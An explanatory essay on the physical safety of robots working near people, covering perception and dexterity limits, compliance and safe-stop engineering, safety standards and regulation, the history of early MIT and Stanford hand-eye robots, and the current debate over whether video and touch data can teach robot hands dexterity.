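# Perception and Dexterity as Limits on the Physical Safety of Robots Near People

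## What a robot must do to be safe near people

Robot safety is the part of machinery safety that deals with injuries robots cause to people. Factories have usually put a fence or other guard between the robot arm and the worker. Collaborative arms on assembly lines, care robots and humanoids work without that barrier, close enough to strike someone. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US workplace-safety regulator's technical manual, lists impact and crushing first among robot hazards and adds that even a harmless-looking arm with a payload of 3 kilograms can be used in a very dangerous application. Safety is harder still in homes and hospitals, where some of the work requires touching people.

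### Detecting, keeping clear and handling

Detecting a person or hazard, stopping or moving away, and physically handling a person are separate abilities, and a robot that is good at one may be very poor at another. Physical handling means deliberate contact that moves, supports, washes, dresses or feeds someone. If a frail woman has just got out of bed and her knees are giving way, a robot in the room might detect the coming fall and alert a nurse, or keep clear of her so that she does not hit her head on its base. It might also have to catch her, take some of her weight and lower her onto the mattress.

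Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, define safety as keeping physical risk within bounds before, during and after contact. They point out that a robot can also fail by being too cautious, because one that only avoids people may stop or back away so often that nobody can work with it. A bedroom robot that backed away whenever the woman came within reach would avoid collisions, but it couldn't help her up from the floor.

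All three abilities depend on perception, which means turning sensor data into facts about the surroundings, such as where a person is and how they are moving. The three abilities need very different facts. In *Safety Requirements for Industrial and Service Robots*, a set of slides from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, Jacobs compares the usual protective sensors. A pressure-sensitive bumper detects contact reliably but cannot detect a person before contact. A light curtain, a row of beams that a person interrupts by walking through, works only in a fixed installation. A laser scanner can be mounted on a moving robot and measures distance, but only in a single plane.

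A scanner sweeping the bedroom at shin height would detect two legs about a metre away, which is enough to stop the wheels. The scanner can't detect that the woman's trunk is tipping, so the robot also needs a camera or depth sensor, and software that estimates her posture and predicts where she will be a moment later. Pagliarani and colleagues list ways this kind of protection can fail: the person passes out of view, the prediction is wrong, or the response comes too late. To catch her, the robot would also need to locate her ribs and upper arms under a nightdress and judge how much weight her legs still carry.

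Holding her would require dexterous manipulation as well as good perception. Dexterous manipulation is the controlled handling of varied objects or bodies, in which the robot adjusts its grip, force and motion as the contact changes. The nearest technical category is the "contact-rich" task. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines such tasks by sustained, changing contact in which motion and force depend on each other. Massaging a person is one example. The category excludes obstacle avoidance, which a robot can complete without touching anything, and simple pick-and-place work, where the contact stays fixed once the gripper has closed.

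Two of the difficulties that Zhang and colleagues describe apply directly to a robot working in a bedroom. First, the physics changes abruptly as the robot's hand goes from free air to impact, then to sticking or sliding, so a controller that suits one phase may be wrong for the next. Second, at the moment of contact, the robot has to both reach a position and limit its force, and these goals conflict.

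A simple calculation shows the conflict. Many controllers make a robot's hand behave like a spring:

F = k × (x_target − x_actual)

Here F is the force, k the stiffness, and the bracket the distance between the hand's programmed position and its actual position. Suppose the software's estimate of where the woman's back is has an error of 2 centimetres, so it aims the hand that far inside her body. If her back does not yield, a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre produces a push of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram load. At 200 newtons per metre, the same error produces 4 newtons.

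Those settings differ in compliance, the degree to which a robot gives way when pushed. Soft materials and mechanical springs also make a robot compliant. A compliant arm tolerates errors of perception, but it has trouble supporting a body. Under a load of 300 newtons, about half the weight of a 60-kilogram person, the soft spring sags by 1.5 metres and the stiff one by 6 centimetres. A controller can add an upward force to cancel the load, but it then needs a good estimate of the load, which changes as soon as the person puts weight on a foot. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a robot that looks compliant can still do harm through speed, inertia, a narrow contact surface or energy stored in its springs.

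### Why machines stop, and when stopping is unsafe

A machine's safe state is the condition its control system puts it in when something goes wrong. For most machinery, this is a stop with the power removed. Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026) explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that this is attractive because an unpowered machine coasts or brakes to a standstill and needs no energy or computation to stay there. Engineers call the immediate removal of power Stop Category 0, and they commonly implement it with a pair of contactors, heavy electrically operated switches that cut the supply to the motors. The same response suits a broken sensor, a software crash and a person in the wrong place, so the control system does not have to identify which has occurred.

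Both main ways of letting robots and people share a space build on this. Speed and separation monitoring keeps a robot far enough from a person that it can always stop before they touch. The distance needed grows with their speeds and the time the robot takes to stop. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps its force and pressure under set limits, which differ from one part of the body to another.

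In the bedroom, the robot should stop if something goes wrong while it is rolling towards the woman, but not while it is holding her. If its arms have no brakes, cutting the power makes them go limp and she falls. If brakes lock the joints, she is left hanging in whatever posture she was in, perhaps with an edge pressing under her ribs, and the robot no longer responds to her. A safe response would be to lower her onto the nearest surface, but that requires power, working sensors and a controlled grip, one of which may have just failed.

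Loss of power can be dangerous even when the robot is not holding anyone. OSHA's manual mentions hydraulic leaks that let an arm drop onto a worker. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft revision of the main standard for care robots, has a separate clause on the hazard of power failure and shutdown.

Robots that balance on two legs have the same problem even when they carry nothing. Ding and colleagues note that a walking biped falls when it loses power, so its safe state has to be a standing posture that its software maintains. Established safety methods do not cover this case, an omission they call the "fail-passive gap". In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) replace the power cut with a fallback controller that steers the robot into a stable stance. They treat the controller's success as a probability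 that depends on what the robot was doing when someone pressed the stop button.

### Safety functions and performance levels

A robot may have a protective behaviour that a safety case cannot rely on. Ding and colleagues worked with a small humanoid whose onboard laser sensor made it stop for obstacles. They left this behaviour out of their safety argument because nobody had established how reliable it was or whether it worked independently of the rest of the robot. They relied instead on a light curtain across the open side of the work area, linked to a safety-rated controller. Even then, they could account for the stopping process only until the stop command left that controller.

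Unlike the laser sensor, the light curtain performs a safety function. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that "serves to fulfil a protective measure". In practice, this means a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury, so the maker has to show how reliable that part is.

The usual measure of that reliability is the performance level, defined in ISO 13849, a standard for machine control systems. It grades how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously, from a to e, with e the strictest. As Ding and colleagues explain, the grade depends on whether the circuit has redundant channels, how long its parts run before a dangerous failure, what share of such failures the system detects by itself, and how well it resists a single cause that disables both channels. Siemens publishes a worked example of an emergency stop that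 reaches level e. It has about seven dangerous failures in a billion hours, of which the two contactors that cut the power contribute one and a half. A walking humanoid has no such contactors, and no comparable figure exists for its balancing software.

Designers choose the level they need based on the risk. Jacobs presents a method that combines the severity of the possible injury, how often or how long a person is exposed, and whether the person could get out of the way. A frail woman in a robot's arms could be badly hurt, is exposed for as long as it holds her, and is unlikely to be able to get away.

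Sensors may be unable to meet the performance level a standard requires. Jacobs reproduces a table from the draft of the first care-robot standard, which set performance level e for collision avoidance on the larger robots that carry people. According to a footnote, the sensing part might not achieve that level, in which case designers were to reduce the sensors' systematic limits as far as was reasonably practicable. The footnote is more than a decade old, but the distinction between a sensor's failures and its limits still matters. A performance level grades failures, and a robot whose camera is working perfectly can still mistake a falling woman for one bending to pick up a slipper.

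### What a standard is and how it binds

These grades and methods come from safety standards. *Consumers and Standards*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. ISO is a non-governmental network of national standards bodies, one for each member country. Its technical committees draft the standards, and the committee for robots is TC 299. An older ISO paper describes committee members as experts on loan from the industries that asked for the standard and will later use it, sometimes joined by others from government agencies, testing laboratories, universities and consumer associations. This brings in people who know the machines, but the woman in the bedroom takes part, if at all, through whoever speaks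 for consumers or patients.

ISO considers consensus reached when no important interest group still opposes a proposal on a substantive issue, even if agreement isn't unanimous. According to *What are Standards?*, an introduction from the International Renewable Energy Agency, the result may lack some of the clarity or detail that particular groups wanted.

Setting standards is also slow. ISO says a new standard takes about three years on average, and revisions can come much later. ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*, dates from 2014. Its revision went to a vote in the second half of 2024, and in June 2026 its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft awaiting approval. Jacobs observes that standards reflect existing, well-known products and established protective measures, so a robot that does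 something new will tend to arrive before the rules for it. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, likewise found that the adaptation of key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

An ISO standard is voluntary because ISO has no power to legislate. It becomes mandatory only in places where a government refers to it in law.

The European Union uses a softer arrangement, in which the Machinery Regulation sets mandatory health and safety requirements but leaves most of the technical detail to "harmonised" standards. European bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace-safety agency. The Regulation fully replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from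 Germany's statutory accident insurers. The European Commission stresses that manufacturers may choose another technical solution. EU-OSHA's *European standards* explains that the authorities presume a product lawful if it complies with the harmonised standard, whereas a manufacturer who takes another route must prove that the product meets the legal requirements. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so complying with a standard that has no requirements for catching a falling person does not show that a robot can do so safely.

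The United States has no equivalent for robots. OSHA's *Robotics* page states that the agency has no specific standards for the robotics industry, and it lists the consensus standards as guidance. It adds that ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, does not apply to healthcare or service robots, although its principles may help there. Even so, Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots* points out that inspectors may base a citation on OSHA's robot manual, under the existing rules on machine guarding and hazardous energy or under the General Duty Clause, which obliges employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. OSHA's remit is worker safety, so this protects the nurse in the bedroom but not the patient, whose protection depends on other law.

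IRENA notes that a standard becomes binding when the parties write it into a contract. A hospital that specifies ISO 13482 in its purchase agreement can hold the supplier to that standard even if national law does not require it.

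## The first robots with eyes and hands, 1961 to 1988

Research on computer-controlled hands guided by their own sensors began at MIT around 1960. Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student of the information theorist Claude Shannon, designed a mechanical hand controlled by the TX-0, an early transistorised computer, according to the Computer History Museum's *MH-1 mechanical hand*. A person normally reads the physical situation, enters the data into a computer and acts on the output. Ernst (1961), in *MH-1, a computer-operated mechanical hand*, set out to transfer part of that role to the machine. Once someone had given the hand a goal, his program had to interpret the surroundings and choose a reasonable course of action.

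Ernst's hand worked by touch. At about the same time Lawrence Roberts, also at MIT, wrote a program that analysed photographs of flat-faced solid objects. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert (1973), in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, counted these two projects as the first important steps towards their own approach. They led MIT's artificial intelligence group, which ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, helped to fund. From the mid-1960s their group and another at Stanford tried to combine a camera with an arm, so that a computer could find an object by sight and pick it up.

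### The Summer Vision Project

*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) aimed to build "a significant part of a visual system" and divided the work among eleven named people. Gerald Sussman coordinated the meetings and shared responsibility for several of the programs. The memo differs from the popular story it inspired, in which an MIT professor told a single undergraduate, usually Sussman, to solve computer vision over the summer.

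Papert set three goals. The first, figure-ground analysis, was to divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". The second, region description, was to work out the shape and surface properties of each area, though Papert thought that in practice this could not be separated from the first. The third, object identification, was to name the objects by matching them against a vocabulary of known ones.

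The camera was an image dissector, which measures brightness at whatever points the computer selects. The programs could measure each point through three colour filters to compute colour and texture, then join neighbouring points with similar values into regions and list each region's size, boundary and neighbours. Another program would compare these lists with stored descriptions. The curved side of a cylinder, for example, would appear as a region with two parallel straight edges and two parallel curved ones.

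The timetable was very optimistic, even for eleven people. In July, the system was to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, had faces of uniform colour or texture, and sat against a plain background. In August, it was to move on to batteries and cigarette packs with writing on them, then to tools and cups.

Four years later, Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, wrote that existing systems worked well only in artificially clean scenes, with very simple objects and few shadows or reflections. Their new goal was a system that could handle a desk top littered with books, pens and telephones. By June 1973 the main MIT vision system could still deal only with flat-faced solids such as blocks, wedges and pyramids. Others at the laboratory had written programs for particular curved objects, including one that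 reconstructed the surface of a sphere from its shading, but the main system could not yet recognise the balls and cylinders that had been a goal in July 1966.

### Block towers and a castle for 1971

In 1965 and 1966, MIT had programs that built towers of blocks under visual control, provided that the light was good and no block hid another. Technology Review's *The Tricky Challenge of Making Machines That See* (1968) reports that in the spring of 1968 the group demonstrated a system that found blocks on a table, estimated their sizes and either stacked them as high as possible or sorted them into piles. The group's first arm was a standard industrial device for handling hazardous materials remotely. Its successor had eight movable joints and could reach around obstacles. Minsky told the magazine that the group did not like to predict how far artificial intelligence could go with the ideas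 then available.

Stanford completed its own block-stacker in May 1967. In a funding proposal written around 1969, the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project called it primitive but complete and admitted it relied on many ad hoc solutions. The group hoped that by 1971 a new system would build "castles", fairly complex constructions of simple blocks, from a description or from one or more views of the finished castle. To do this, the robot would first have to guide its arm precisely by sight, pick a specified object out of a complicated scene, and turn it the right way round.

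In the same proposal, the group admitted that work on the physical world had "gone slower than was anticipated". The group gave two reasons. Setting up a computer that could control equipment in real time while also serving ordinary users had been harder and more expensive than expected, and assembling good computer scientists whose main interest was vision had taken a long time. The group believed it had largely overcome both of these resource problems, with ten graduate students now working on perception. Elsewhere in the proposal, however, it acknowledged that the usual method of analysing a scene was itself inadequate.

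MIT's forecasts became bolder. In 1973 Minsky and Papert listed several milestones and wrote that they would be surprised if any took as much as three years. In one, a person would tell the computer in ordinary English to check an unfamiliar circuit board and replace a faulty diode. In another, a robot would make a cup of instant coffee.

### Why the blocks world did not scale

Lighting made edges hard to find even in scenes of plain blocks. In *1968–1969 Progress Report*, Minsky and Papert (1969) examined brightness measurements from a scene of three dull white cubes against a dark background. The outer edges produced a clear jump in brightness, but so did shadows. One cube was reflected in the top of another, a front edge had a highlight, two cubes met in a narrow crack, and a corner had a spot of dirt on it. The brightness near a mark was often not enough for an edge-finding program to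 tell whether the mark was part of a cube.

Most earlier programs removed noise, sharpened the picture, extracted edges and corners, grouped them into objects and identified the objects, always in that order. Minsky and Papert blamed this fixed sequence for the poor results, because each stage passed its mistakes to the next. If each of five stages is right 90 per cent of the time, mistakes are independent and any one mistake spoils the result, the whole sequence succeeds only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Improving one stage helps little, and a later stage cannot recover an edge that an earlier one has discarded.

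Occlusion, where one object hides part of another, made scenes even harder to interpret. Adolfo Guzman's program SEE grouped the regions of a line drawing into separate bodies, and it worked remarkably well when the drawing was perfect. But if the edge-finder missed an interior line, SEE might report one object where there were two. The Stanford group thought Guzman's success had done some harm because it led people to look for a program that could produce perfect line drawings.

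MIT addressed this by letting later stages rerun earlier ones. Arnold Griffith's system began with an edge-finder that missed many lines but seldom reported false ones. A second program looked for places where a line ought to be, for example because a region had an implausible shape, and a more sensitive test then checked only those places. This reduced the candidates from thousands to tens. It worked because the programmers knew what blocks are like. Manuel Blum showed that for structures made entirely of rectangular solids, the outer profile alone was enough to reconstruct many of the interior edges.

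That knowledge does not carry over to people or clothing. Nine numbers completely describe a rectangular block: three each for its dimensions, position and orientation. A sleeve has no comparable description, and its shape changes when a robot grasps it. When a person is under a blanket, it is hard to tell from their outline where their elbows are.

Measuring distance from a single picture depended on a similar shortcut. The Stanford group called the assumption that objects stand on a known flat surface a cornerstone of all robot perception. If the camera is at height h above the table and sees the base of an object at an angle θ below the horizontal, the horizontal distance to the object is:

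d = h / tan θ

The formula gives the wrong distance for anything above the table. If the camera is 1 metre above the table and a person's forearm is 10 centimetres above it, at a horizontal distance of 1 metre from the camera, the tangent of the angle is 0.9. The formula then gives 1.11 metres, which is 11 centimetres too far. With the stiff controller from the bedroom example, the robot would push with more than 500 newtons if the forearm did not yield.

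Clutter raised the question of how much detail to keep. For its experimental vehicle, the Stanford group proposed dividing a road scene into regions so as to make this total as small as possible:

c = Σ [a × perimeter + b × area × inhomogeneity + 1]

The sum runs over all the regions, and inhomogeneity measures how much brightness or colour varies inside each one. Boundaries and mixed regions both increase the total. With a small b, the program treats a tree as a single blob, which is what a driver needs, while with a very large b it picks out each twig. A setting that ignores twigs may also ignore a finger, because a long thin shape needs a lot of boundary for its area.

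The robots were also programmed as if nothing else in the scene would move. Woodham (1972), in *Visual Feedback in a Coordinated Hand-Eye System*, a thesis proposal at MIT, explained that the robot's model of the world changed only when the robot itself did something. The system recorded the scene with the arm out of view, moved the arm without using the camera, then withdrew the arm and recorded the scene again. Unexpected events, Woodham wrote, "go without notice or are fatal", probably meaning fatal to the program. If a person reached across the table after the camera had recorded the scene, the robot would not detect them until the next picture.

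As a remedy, Woodham proposed a coffee-making robot that would keep its hand in view while it worked. As dark coffee rose in a pale cup, the camera would track the level and the arm would slow the pouring. Woodham planned to start with flat-sided cups and pots because the existing vision system could handle them.

### Touch and contact

In 1970 Minsky and Papert gave three reasons for concentrating on vision at MIT: their simple arm was good enough for what the programs could do, visual feedback was making it more versatile, and they were not confident they had the beginnings of a "decisive" theory of coordinated action. They warned that inadequate hands would soon limit the programs, and that ARPA's projects would need dexterous hands with good touch sensors within two or three years. In June 1973 they admitted that touch had been part of their earliest proposal, but that the laboratory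 had long deferred work on it because usable vision had proved so difficult.

Some of the early findings about contact still apply to robots near people. Minsky and Papert (1973) explained in *Proposal to ARPA for Continuation of Micro-Automation Development* why a robot cannot judge a collision well from how hard its motors are working. The force on an object it hits comes partly from the motors and partly from the momentum of the moving arm. The motor measurements miss the second part, and calculating it with a computer model requires finding a small difference between large, noisy numbers. A force sensor in the wrist measures the contact directly.

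An arm keeps moving briefly after its sensor is triggered. A hand moving at 1 metre per second travels another 5 centimetres if the arm slows down at 10 metres per second squared. Minsky and Papert's answer was a wrist that could relax on contact, so that the hand gave way while the heavier upper arm slowed down behind it. They wanted this compliance for delicate assembly. David Silver used a force-sensing wrist at MIT to turn cranks and screw on nuts, tasks in which the metal parts constrain the motion and can withstand being pushed.

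Robot hands improved during the 1980s. *Active Touch Sensing* (Hillis, 1981) described a robot finger that recognised small objects by touch, using hundreds of pressure sensors in an area the size of a fingertip. For Hillis, a hand that could roll a screw between its fingers and feel which end was which was still in the future. *A Survey of Dextrous Manipulation* (Grupen and Henderson, 1986) called the field rapidly growing and quite successful, and the new hands remarkably humanlike. The hard part was now controlling them, and researchers had not settled whether a robot hand should resemble a human one.

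### Dreyfus and Papert

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, had been arguing since 1965 that such difficulties were fundamental. In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, he maintained that the bodily side of intelligent behaviour had caused artificial intelligence the most trouble. He argued that people recognise things from the whole to the parts. For example, the same hazy film on an apple looks like dust if we think the apple is wax and like moisture if we think it is fresh. In his view, a digital computer has to build the whole from separately defined details, whereas a person's body approaches a situation with partly formed expectations that fill in as the person acts. Dreyfus concluded that no robot running a program of rules and search could match the abilities people have because of their bodies.

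In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) had already replied to Dreyfus's earlier articles. He mocked the suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong, arguing that whether a particular arm can intercept a ball is a routine engineering question on which existential philosophy has no bearing. His more serious objection was that Dreyfus treated the failure of one method as proof that every method would fail, and drew conclusions about all computers from the small machines of the 1950s. Papert also rejected the charge that the field had stalled, writing, "There is no stagnation." He compared the field to aviation, where early builders made and flew whole aeroplanes, while later engineers did specialised work that an outsider might not recognise as progress.

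Papert and Dreyfus were closer on vision than the tone of this reply suggests. A year later, Minsky and Papert concluded that a program often could not identify an edge without knowing something about the whole scene. They took this as a reason to reorganise the program, while Dreyfus took a similar observation as a reason to expect failure. Papert had the stronger argument about what was possible in principle, because a list of failures cannot show that something is impossible, and cameras and computers now find people in ordinary rooms. Dreyfus had the better case on how long it would take, since the cups of August 1966 were still a research topic at MIT in 1973.

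### Were the researchers optimistic about safety?

The optimism in the MIT and Stanford documents concerned what robots would be able to see and do. The documents contain no forecast that robots would be safe around people, and they rarely mention the subject.

The Stanford group came closest to discussing physical safety in its account of visual perception, which it arranged in levels from points of light through lines, regions and objects up to the whole situation. Its example of the highest level was "Danger. Collision imminent." The group was describing human awareness and did not say how quickly a robot would have to reach that level or what it should do next. It was more specific about the vehicle, writing that a program must verify with high reliability that the road was clear.

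At MIT, Minsky and Papert suggested in 1973 that a program for watching people could warn someone who came dangerously close to the edge of a platform. This is a safety application in the modern sense, but the hazard was the platform, not a robot. They also recommended Silver's new arm partly because it was "less dangerous" than the old equipment, which suggests that people in the laboratory knew the old arm could hurt them. Minsky and Papert did not explain how, or give a limit on speed or force.

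Woodham's proposal for a coffee robot focuses on preventing spills, with safeguards against pouring into a fallen cup, overfilling a cup and knocking one over with the spoon. At the end, a person reaches into the arm's working area to pick up the coffee. Woodham did not discuss what would happen if the person reached in early, while the arm was moving and holding a hot drink.

The researchers did not treat contact with a person as a research problem, so their successes with blocks provided no evidence about such contact. They were not necessarily careless. Researchers write proposals to win funds for open problems, and a laboratory may have had rules about standing clear of the arm that nobody thought worth including.

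### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had earlier worked on the Stanford vehicle, published the best-known statement of this pattern in his book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. Dreyfus had already quoted a similar prediction by Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, that flexible senses, hands and legs would come long after a flexible artificial brain.

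Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built these abilities into large parts of the brain, where they operate without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it feels hard because people are not yet very good at it. Seeing a cup feels easy because we are unaware of the work the brain does. People who judge difficulty by introspection will therefore misjudge which tasks are hard, as happened with the summer timetable of 1966.

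The MIT progress report of 1969 describes one part of the group struggling to find the edges of white cubes, while another part had a program for symbolic mathematics that found an error in a published integral. Another program solved calculus problems stated in English, but it failed on one about a ladder sliding down a wall because it had no way to determine that the foot of the ladder moves along the ground.

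Other parts of the record fit the evolutionary explanation less well. Language is recent in evolutionary terms, yet in 1970 Minsky and Papert listed everyday understanding of people's desires and of economics, along with space and time, as subjects on which programs hardly approached a small child. Computers did well at tasks that a programmer could state completely, such as an integral or a board game, and this separates the successes from the failures at least as well as evolutionary age does. Some of the delay also had ordinary causes, because Stanford lacked a suitable computer and enough vision researchers, and MIT put off the work on touch. The evolutionary age of an ability also does not predict which of the hard problems will be solved first. Sight and grasping both evolved long ago, but machine perception has since advanced much further than dexterous manipulation.

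## Whether robots are now learning dexterity

Machine perception improved faster than dexterity partly because engineers stopped writing descriptions of objects themselves. Since 2012 they have trained networks on large collections of labelled pictures, and the edge-finding programs of the blocks world have largely fallen out of use. Several companies now hope to train robot hands in a similar way, usually with a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera pictures and a written instruction and outputs movement commands.

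In September 2025 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that this training would fail because the data leave out touch. Brooks led a humanoid research group at MIT and later worked at the companies that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot. He also has a commercial interest in the question, because his present company builds wheeled warehouse robots. He describes investors asking why anyone would bother building them when humanoids were about to take over the work.

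### The argument from speech, pictures and text

Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all improved greatly once engineers let networks learn from large amounts of data. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from such cases in 2019 that building human knowledge into a system tends to get in the way of methods that use more computing power. Brooks replies that engineers had carefully prepared the input in all three cases.

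Speech systems usually process the microphone signal before using it. Typically, software samples the sound about 16,000 times a second, boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the result into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds, and measures the strength of each frequency band. Much of this processing comes from telephone engineering, where engineers wanted to compress a voice as far as possible without losing the words.

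Engineers arrange an image's pixels in a grid that keeps neighbouring pixels together. A convolutional network applies the same small detectors across the grid, so it recognises a cat anywhere in the image. Kunihiko Fukushima modelled an early version of this network on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models receive text as fragments from a vocabulary of about 50,000 and convert each fragment into a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3) that reflects which other fragments could take its place.

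Brooks concluded that training on video of people's hands would not produce human dexterity, because that dexterity depends on touch. People had already invented ways to store and send sounds, pictures and words. A telephone signal, for example, kept enough of the speech for a listener to understand it, so a network could learn from it. Nobody had developed a comparable way to record a touch, send it elsewhere and let another person feel it. Brooks predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

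Brooks also thinks the networks are learning the wrong thing. Most learn a policy, a rule that turns the current sensor readings directly into the next action. People seem to follow a plan made of smaller steps and use touch to adjust it as they go.

Three examples can show that prepared input helped, but not that learning is impossible without it. Video is also a well-prepared input. The disagreement is therefore about whether video of a hand at work contains enough information about the forces involved, which experiments can test.

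### What fingertips contribute

Brooks's most vivid evidence is two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to pick a match out of the box, fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table, then goes back to the box and fumbles a match into position. This time she takes about 28 seconds, four times as long.

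The films show one person, and she eventually lights the match without touch at her fingertips. She could still see what she was doing, feel with the rest of her hand and sense the effort in her muscles. Fingertip touch did make her much faster and more reliable. Dropping a match also has minor consequences.

According to a 1979 review that Brooks cites, the hairless skin of one hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond mainly to changes in pressure, while others keep responding to steady pressure. They also differ in how large a patch of skin each one covers.

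Merkel cells respond to gentle indentation and help people feel shape and texture. Meissner corpuscles pick up the faint vibrations from an object starting to slip. Pacinian corpuscles lie deeper and detect other vibrations, and Ruffini endings respond to stretching of the skin. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force. A carer supporting a wet forearm can therefore feel it start to slide and tighten her grip slightly, perhaps before a camera could detect the movement.

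### Robot hands that can feel

Robot hands have gained a good deal of touch sensing since Brooks wrote. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of work up to early November 2026, lists a hand from Xiaomi with 1,500 touch-sensing points. The fingertips of Figure's humanoid, Figure 03, can sense a force equal to the weight of 3 grams. The hand of Tesla's Optimus V3 has 22 joints and touch sensors in its fingertips. A research fingertip called Digit 360 uses a tiny camera to film the inside of its soft skin and resolves about 8.3 million points.

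These counts aren't comparable with the 17,000 receptors, because a camera pixel and a nerve ending measure different things. It is also unclear how much sensing a hand needs. In one study that Pei reviews, researchers cut the sensors on a robot hand from 92 to 21 and kept 93 per cent of its performance. In another, a hand with sensors that detected only whether they were touching something rotated objects without vision. Pei tentatively suggests that coarse sensing over a wide area may be enough for a stable grasp, but that detecting slip or inserting a small part needs fine detail.

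Researchers have also begun to record touch. One project, UVTA, trained a robot on pictures, hand motion and touch recorded from people at work. The robot succeeded 70 per cent of the time, against 29 per cent for the best competing method, and was still improving at 1,000 demonstrations per task. The competing method also used touch, so the difference does not measure what touch alone adds. Another project, FTP-1, trained on about 3,000 hours of data from 21 kinds of sensor. These recordings weaken Brooks's claim that touch cannot be stored. His comparison with the telephone holds up better, because sensors still differ so much that a model trained on one transfers only partly to another.

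Pei finds that most models that combine touch with vision and language have been tested on simple grippers or on inserting parts, and that there is little evidence about how they perform on hands with 20 or more joints. Simulated touch has so far been a poor substitute for real touch. One robot hand, trained in simulation to grasp by touch alone, succeeded with real objects only 27 per cent of the time.

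The time between control updates matters too. If a stiff hand keeps advancing into a surface that does not yield, the force added before the next update is:

ΔF = k × v / f

Here k is the stiffness, v the speed and f the number of updates per second. At 5,000 newtons per metre and 0.25 metres per second, the force rises by 39 newtons before a model that updates 32 times a second can respond. At 1,000 updates a second, it rises by only 1.25 newtons. Designers therefore often put a small, fast controller underneath the large model. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* notes that one of the newest models runs on cloud servers, which adds a further delay.

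Robot hands also break. According to Pei, companies that install robots reported that some popular hands failed after about 50 grasps of a 5-kilogram object, which is about half the weight of a 60-kilogram person's leg.

### The companies' case for video

Figure, a Californian humanoid company, set out the opposing view in the same month as Brooks's essay. It argued that everyday video of people should carry over directly to a humanoid, because a humanoid sees from roughly a person's height and has similar joints. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reported that a robot trained only on first-person human video could find its way through cluttered rooms. The result was impressive, but the task did not require the robot to grip anything.

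A year later, the company had a larger video collection called Index. Alexander Levi's column in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports that people record daily activities with a phone app and wearable cameras, adding about 35 minutes of video every second. That works out to about 50,000 hours a day. Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* summarises the reasoning: language models kept improving because the internet supplied vast amounts of human text, and robots have lacked an equivalent.

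Figure tested this by training two versions of its Helix 2.5 model on the same examples of household chores. The version that started from random settings succeeded in 9 per cent of trials, while the version that had first learned from Index succeeded in 56 per cent. Because everything else stayed the same, this is good evidence that human video helps a robot to use its hands.

It is harder to say how far video can take a robot. Pei describes a project called EgoScale in which the model's prediction error fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the hours of human video:

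error = a − b × log₁₀(hours)

Every tenfold increase in video lowers the error by the same amount, b, so each further reduction of that size takes ten times as much new recording as the last. Going from 100,000 hours to a million, for example, lowers the error only as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

The kind of data also matters. In Liber-0, another project in Pei's survey, 10,000 hours of glove recordings trained a robot better than 2 million hours of web video. The advantage may not come from touch, because gloves also track the fingers more precisely than a camera does. Still, the result suggests that more video cannot make up for everything video leaves out.

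Figure has used touch sensors as well as cameras in its robots. *Introducing Helix 02*, about the model before Helix 2.5, lists fingertip touch sensors and palm cameras among the model's inputs. A robot can both learn from video and feel through its fingertips, and Figure has moved towards using both.

### What robots could do by December 2026

The Helix 2.5 trials, described in Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), are among the most informative because Figure set strict rules in advance. The robot worked in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where Figure had collected no data, with toys, towels and bedding that had not appeared in its training. It had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold towels so that the corners met to within an inch, or make a bed with the quilt pulled smooth. Each task had a time limit, and a trial counted as a failure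 if the robot only partly succeeded or a person stepped in for safety.

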